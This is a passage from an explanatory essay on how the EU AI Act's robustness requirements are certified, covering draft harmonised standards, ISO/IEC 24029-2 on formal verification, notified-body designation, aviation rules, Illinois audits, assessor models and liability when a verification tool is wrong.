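Companies can meet the Act's requirements without following a harmonised standard. But according to the European Commission, a system that complies with one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. The presumption starts only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the Official Journal.

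Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. The robustness standard is hard to find because the committee has rearranged the parts of prEN 18229. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official website on standards, used to list the draft prEN 18229-2 as "Accuracy and robustness". Its newer list from July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), gives the first three parts as logging, transparency and human oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, has since opened separate projects for accuracy and robustness, both dated 4 August 2026. Accuracy is now Part 4, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists robustness as Part 5.

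The old number still causes confusion. DIN keeps the title "Accuracy and robustness" for Part 2, although its summary describes a standard on transparency. A robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also refers readers to prEN 18229-2, but the new draft with that number is about transparency.

DIN gives no publication date for Part 5. The August date may only record when the committee split up an existing draft, so the work could be further along than it suggests. But Part 5 is late. In October 2025 the standards bodies were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. To speed up the work, they had a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation goes well, and to leave the consultation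 comments for the next edition. By July 2026 they had published the quality management standard, but the robustness standard still has to go through consultation, publication and the Commission's review.

For medical devices, about half of the notified bodies in the Austrian institute's survey needed 13 to 18 months from signed agreement to certificate. At that pace, a manufacturer who wants a certificate by 2 August 2028 has to sign the agreement between February and July 2027, possibly before the robustness standard exists.

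Even when it does, it probably won't contain a pass mark such as 95% of images at an epsilon of 2/255. The planned standards are horizontal, so the same text has to cover every kind of system, from hiring software to tumour detectors. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises this, arguing that nobody can assess robustness without knowing which aspect of performance has to stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it will operate. These depend on the use, the data and the model. The paper proposes several layers of standards, with general rules supplemented by more specific ones for particular contexts.

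That proposal makes sense for verification, because a group of radiologists and scanner makers could agree on how much noise a scan may contain, and a general committee could not. But if one general document has taken this long, dozens of specific ones will take longer, and the first could be out of date before the last appears.

### A standard about proofs

One standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, deals directly with formal verification. IEC (2023) describes it as a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods that prove robustness properties of neural networks.

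The contents list of ISO/IEC (2023) names four properties, each with its own criterion. Stability corresponds roughly to the formula for local robustness. Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the inputs change. Relevance concerns which inputs influence a decision, for example whether a tumour detector responds to the tissue or to a label in the corner of the scan. Reachability concerns which states a system can enter, as in the competition on control loops.

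This gives a provider and an assessor a shared vocabulary, which they need because a result of "proved" means little unless both know which property was proved and over which inputs. But the published scope covers how to use formal methods and doesn't mention a required disturbance size or a required share of successful proofs. A provider could therefore follow the method with a disturbance bound (epsilon) of 1/255 or 8/255. The scope also doesn't treat a proof as sufficient for certification.

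A proof alone isn't enough to meet Article 15 of the AI Act. Even a perfect proof about small pixel changes doesn't show that the system copes with a failed sensor or that nobody tampered with its training data. Following ISO/IEC 24029-2 doesn't give a presumption of conformity either, because it isn't a harmonised standard under the Act. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* lists a European version in development, but the last recorded step is from January 2023.

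A provider can still put proofs in the technical file that every high-risk system must have. Nothing in the Act prevents an assessor from giving them a lot of weight, but an assessor who has never used a verifier may give them very little, and the provider could not tell from either standard that the assessor was wrong.

### Accreditation and designation

Assessors can receive two kinds of official approval, accreditation and designation. A national accreditation body accredits a company after examining it and finding it competent for a particular kind of work. A member state's notifying authority designates a company to act as a notified body under a particular law. Accreditation often helps a company get designated, but only a designated company can issue the certificates that the law requires.

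A company can get accredited to certify AI management systems against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It checks whether a developer has suitable policies, responsibilities and records, but doesn't test any model's robustness. The European Commission notes that the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the AI Act. A developer with this certificate still has to go through the Act's own procedure.

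Each designation is also limited by codes that the European Parliament and Council added to the Act to describe what a notified body may assess. A body that wants to assess tumour software needs the code for medical devices, AIP 0111, and probably the code for systems that process images and video, AIH 0204. AI agents come under AIH 0401, "other emerging AI technologies". These codes are broad. AIH 0204 covers everything from a classifier for the ten digits to a model that analyses hours of video, so a manufacturer can't infer from it that the body has anyone who understands a verifier's output.

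Certification companies such as DEKRA and BSI already act as notified bodies for medical devices. Under the amendment, these bodies can assess AI requirements without a new designation if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, their power to assess without that designation lasts 18 months from July 2026, which, read literally, would end it six months before the requirements apply to medical devices. The binding article sets only the deadline for applying, so a body with a pending application can probably continue assessing, but a manufacturer planning for 2028 may want to confirm this.

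When a certification company announces an approval for AI, a manufacturer should check whether it is an accreditation or a designation, under which law, and for which codes. An accreditation is evidence of competence, but it doesn't allow the company to issue the certificate the manufacturer needs.

### Aviation

The AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. When the Commission writes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The 2026 amendment extended this duty to more articles of the aviation law. Article 15 of the Act will therefore influence the rules for a runway detector, but EASA will remain in charge of certifying the detector.

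EASA began this work with NPA 2025-07, a proposal it published for comment in November 2025. The proposal contains specifications and guidance on AI trustworthiness. Its technical basis is a series of EASA concept papers, which now includes a proposed third issue from June 2026.

The second issue, from 2024, already went into more detail than Article 15. Under it, an applicant has to verify two properties separately. The first is stability, meaning that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output under any of the conditions the system is designed for. The second is robustness in adverse conditions. The applicant then has to verify both again on the version of the model that will run on the aircraft's computer. A developer who had only the verifier's proof about the original network would fail this last step. The step is needed because some networks react to rounding,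 so a proof about the original may not hold for the version on the aircraft.

Neither the concept paper nor the European standards prescribe an epsilon. In aviation, though, the applicant and the authority agree on the means of compliance in advance. For a runway detector, they could agree on how much camera shake and how low a sun it must handle, and the applicant could then prove or test its robustness within those limits. A manufacturer under the AI Act often has to make these choices alone, without knowing whether anyone will object later.

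### Annual audits in Illinois

American states have started with the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Illinois will require large developers of such models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls this the first state law to require such audits.

A European notified body assesses a particular system for a particular use, while the Illinois law provides for audits of the developer. Auditing the developer is sensible for language models because they have no full specification to check against, so an auditor can learn more from how the company tests its models and what it does when a test fails. An auditor could ask, for example, whether the company tried adaptive attacks on its defences or only a fixed list of attacks.

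An annual audit will be out of date for much of the year if the company releases a new model every few months. An audit report also doesn't guarantee robustness, although a customer might think it does. A company can follow all its procedures and still release a model that gives dangerous answers to a new kind of prompt.

### The case for self-assessment

The provider knows the system better than anyone. It has the weights, the training data and the log of failed runs, and it can repeat every check as soon as it retrains the system. An outside assessor has to ask for all of this and then needs months to understand it.

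Robustness evidence is also better suited to self-assessment than most evidence, because other people can recheck much of it. If a provider keeps its proofs and exact weights, an authority can rerun the checks years later, and a provider that expects this has little reason to invent a result.

How much this deters false results depends on how often authorities rerun the files. If they rerun the files of one provider in 20 each year, a provider with a false result has a 5% chance of being caught in any year and about a 40% chance over ten years. Automated reruns take little effort, so authorities could check a much larger share of files this way than by reading them.

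Replaying a proof doesn't check the choices made before it. A provider whose launch depends on the result may choose a small epsilon or leave out the winter recordings without intending to deceive anyone, and the calculations will still replay perfectly. The separate in-house test team that Durand and colleagues recommend would help, but it has the same employer and launch date.

### The case for paid assessors

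An assessor who has examined 40 tumour detectors knows how they tend to fail, while each manufacturer has seen only its own. If five earlier products lost accuracy on scans from older machines, the assessor will ask the sixth manufacturer about older machines, a question that no verifier would have prompted. The assessor also has no product to launch, and the AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and bars them from consultancy that conflicts with their assessments.

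The main weakness is that the provider chooses and pays the notified body. Under the European Commission's Article 43, a provider of face recognition may pick any notified body. A body with a reputation for asking about older machines may lose customers to one that doesn't. Authorities can withdraw a designation, but they have to notice the problem first, which is hard because a lenient assessment produces the same certificate as a strict one.

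The amendment's procedure for systems under the AI Office deals with part of this problem. The provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body, so the provider no longer seems to choose the body. The provider still pays, but a body that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission. Governments could extend this procedure to other systems without building large laboratories of their own.

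Some certification companies also have a commercial interest in particular tools, as TÜV SÜD does through its partnership with QuantPi. Such a company may have a reason not to look for faults in the tool that produced the evidence it is assessing, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

### The case for public authorities

The people a detector misses usually aren't its customers. A pedestrian has no contract with the car maker and can't choose a stricter assessor. A public authority acts for such people, doesn't depend on providers for repeat business, and can keep a product off the market. It can also see incidents from every manufacturer.

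The AI Office has stronger powers than a company does. The European Parliament and Council allow the office to order access to a system and an explanation of it, enter business premises and copy records. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by the office can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

It is hard to find enough people who can use these powers well. The amendment calls for the Commission to provide the AI Office with permanent staff with the necessary expertise, and allows the office to appoint outside experts and auditors. But the best candidates are also the people AI companies most want to hire.

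An authority that can't do all the certification work itself has to rely on others, sometimes on the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets selected Boeing employees do parts of the certification work on Boeing's aircraft, so the FAA's certificates rest partly on evidence that isn't independent of Boeing. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, a congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that the arrangement created conflicts of interest.

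### Access to the weights

Annex VII of the AI Act gives notified bodies access to the provider's material in stages, and the amendment extends these stages to products such as medical devices. The body starts with the documentation and, where relevant, full access to the training and test data. It can ask the provider for more tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can demand the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary and every other reasonable means has failed.

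Under Annex VII, a provider can refuse to give an assessor the model's weights until other methods have proved insufficient. This protects trade secrets, but it suits some kinds of robustness evidence better than others. An assessor can run 3,000 random tests without the weights, but needs them from the beginning to replay a proof or run projected gradient descent properly. A provider who relies on proofs should offer the weights, since an assessor who can't check a proof has little reason to give it credit.

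The assessor could bring a checker and run it on the provider's computers, so the weights don't have to leave the provider's premises. The assessor could then compare the hash of the weights file with that of the product on sale to confirm that they match. The assessor has to supply the checker and see it run, because a provider who controls the whole computer could make it print "accepted" for anything.

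Sometimes the provider doesn't have full access either. Under the Act, a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, describe known failures and allow targeted access for testing, unless it clearly stated from the start that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital supplier that ignores such a statement takes on all of the provider's duties for a model it can't examine.

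### When the tool was wrong

Suppose a company sells software that finds tumours, and its file contains 1,000 proofs from a verifier with the average-pooling bug. Some of the proofs are false. A notified body accepts the file, and the software later misses a tumour because the image was slightly noisy.

The company is responsible first, because every provider of a high-risk system has to sign a declaration of conformity and, by signing, takes responsibility for meeting the Act's requirements. This holds even if a program wrote the evidence or a notified body approved it. The patient can also rely on the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes the defect excessively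 difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely.

The company might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. The directive allows this defence in principle, but it depends on the state of scientific knowledge, not on what the company knew. Anyone could have tested the verifier with planted counterexamples and found the bug, so the defence would probably fail.

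Claims against the notified body are less certain. The closest precedent is the case of PIP, a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German company TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to test devices or make unannounced visits, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply. The court left the conditions for compensating patients largely to national law, and national courts have reached different results. By this reasoning, a notified body that accepted 1,000 proofs without replaying them might escape liability if nothing looked wrong. Once the bug is public, accepting more proofs from that version would be much harder to defend. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability, so a successful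 claimant would have a good chance of being paid.

An authority is harder to sue, because a claimant against an EU body such as EASA generally has to show a sufficiently serious breach of the law, and an honest mistake about a difficult technical question may not qualify. A notified body acts on the Commission's behalf when the Commission entrusts it with an assessment. The amendment allows the Commission to withdraw the work if the body does it badly, but contains no rule on which of them compensates the patient.

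The verifier's maker will probably pay nothing. The verifier isn't part of the product, so the patient has no obvious claim against its maker, and the company's claim depends on its contract. The AI Act requires some tool suppliers to agree in writing to give the provider the information and help it needs, and the amendment added fines for breaking this rule. But the rule covers tools "used or integrated in" a high-risk system, which may not include a program that only analyses one. It also exempts tools that are public under a free and open-source licence, as many of the leading verifiers are.

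This result is reasonable for a university group that publishes a verifier for research, but it leaves the company with nobody to share the blame if it uses a free verifier. A commercial supplier could charge for accepting some of the blame, and would then have to estimate how often its verifier is wrong. Insurers would want the same estimate before setting a price, and they could get part of it by rechecking a random sample of the company's proofs with a different checker.
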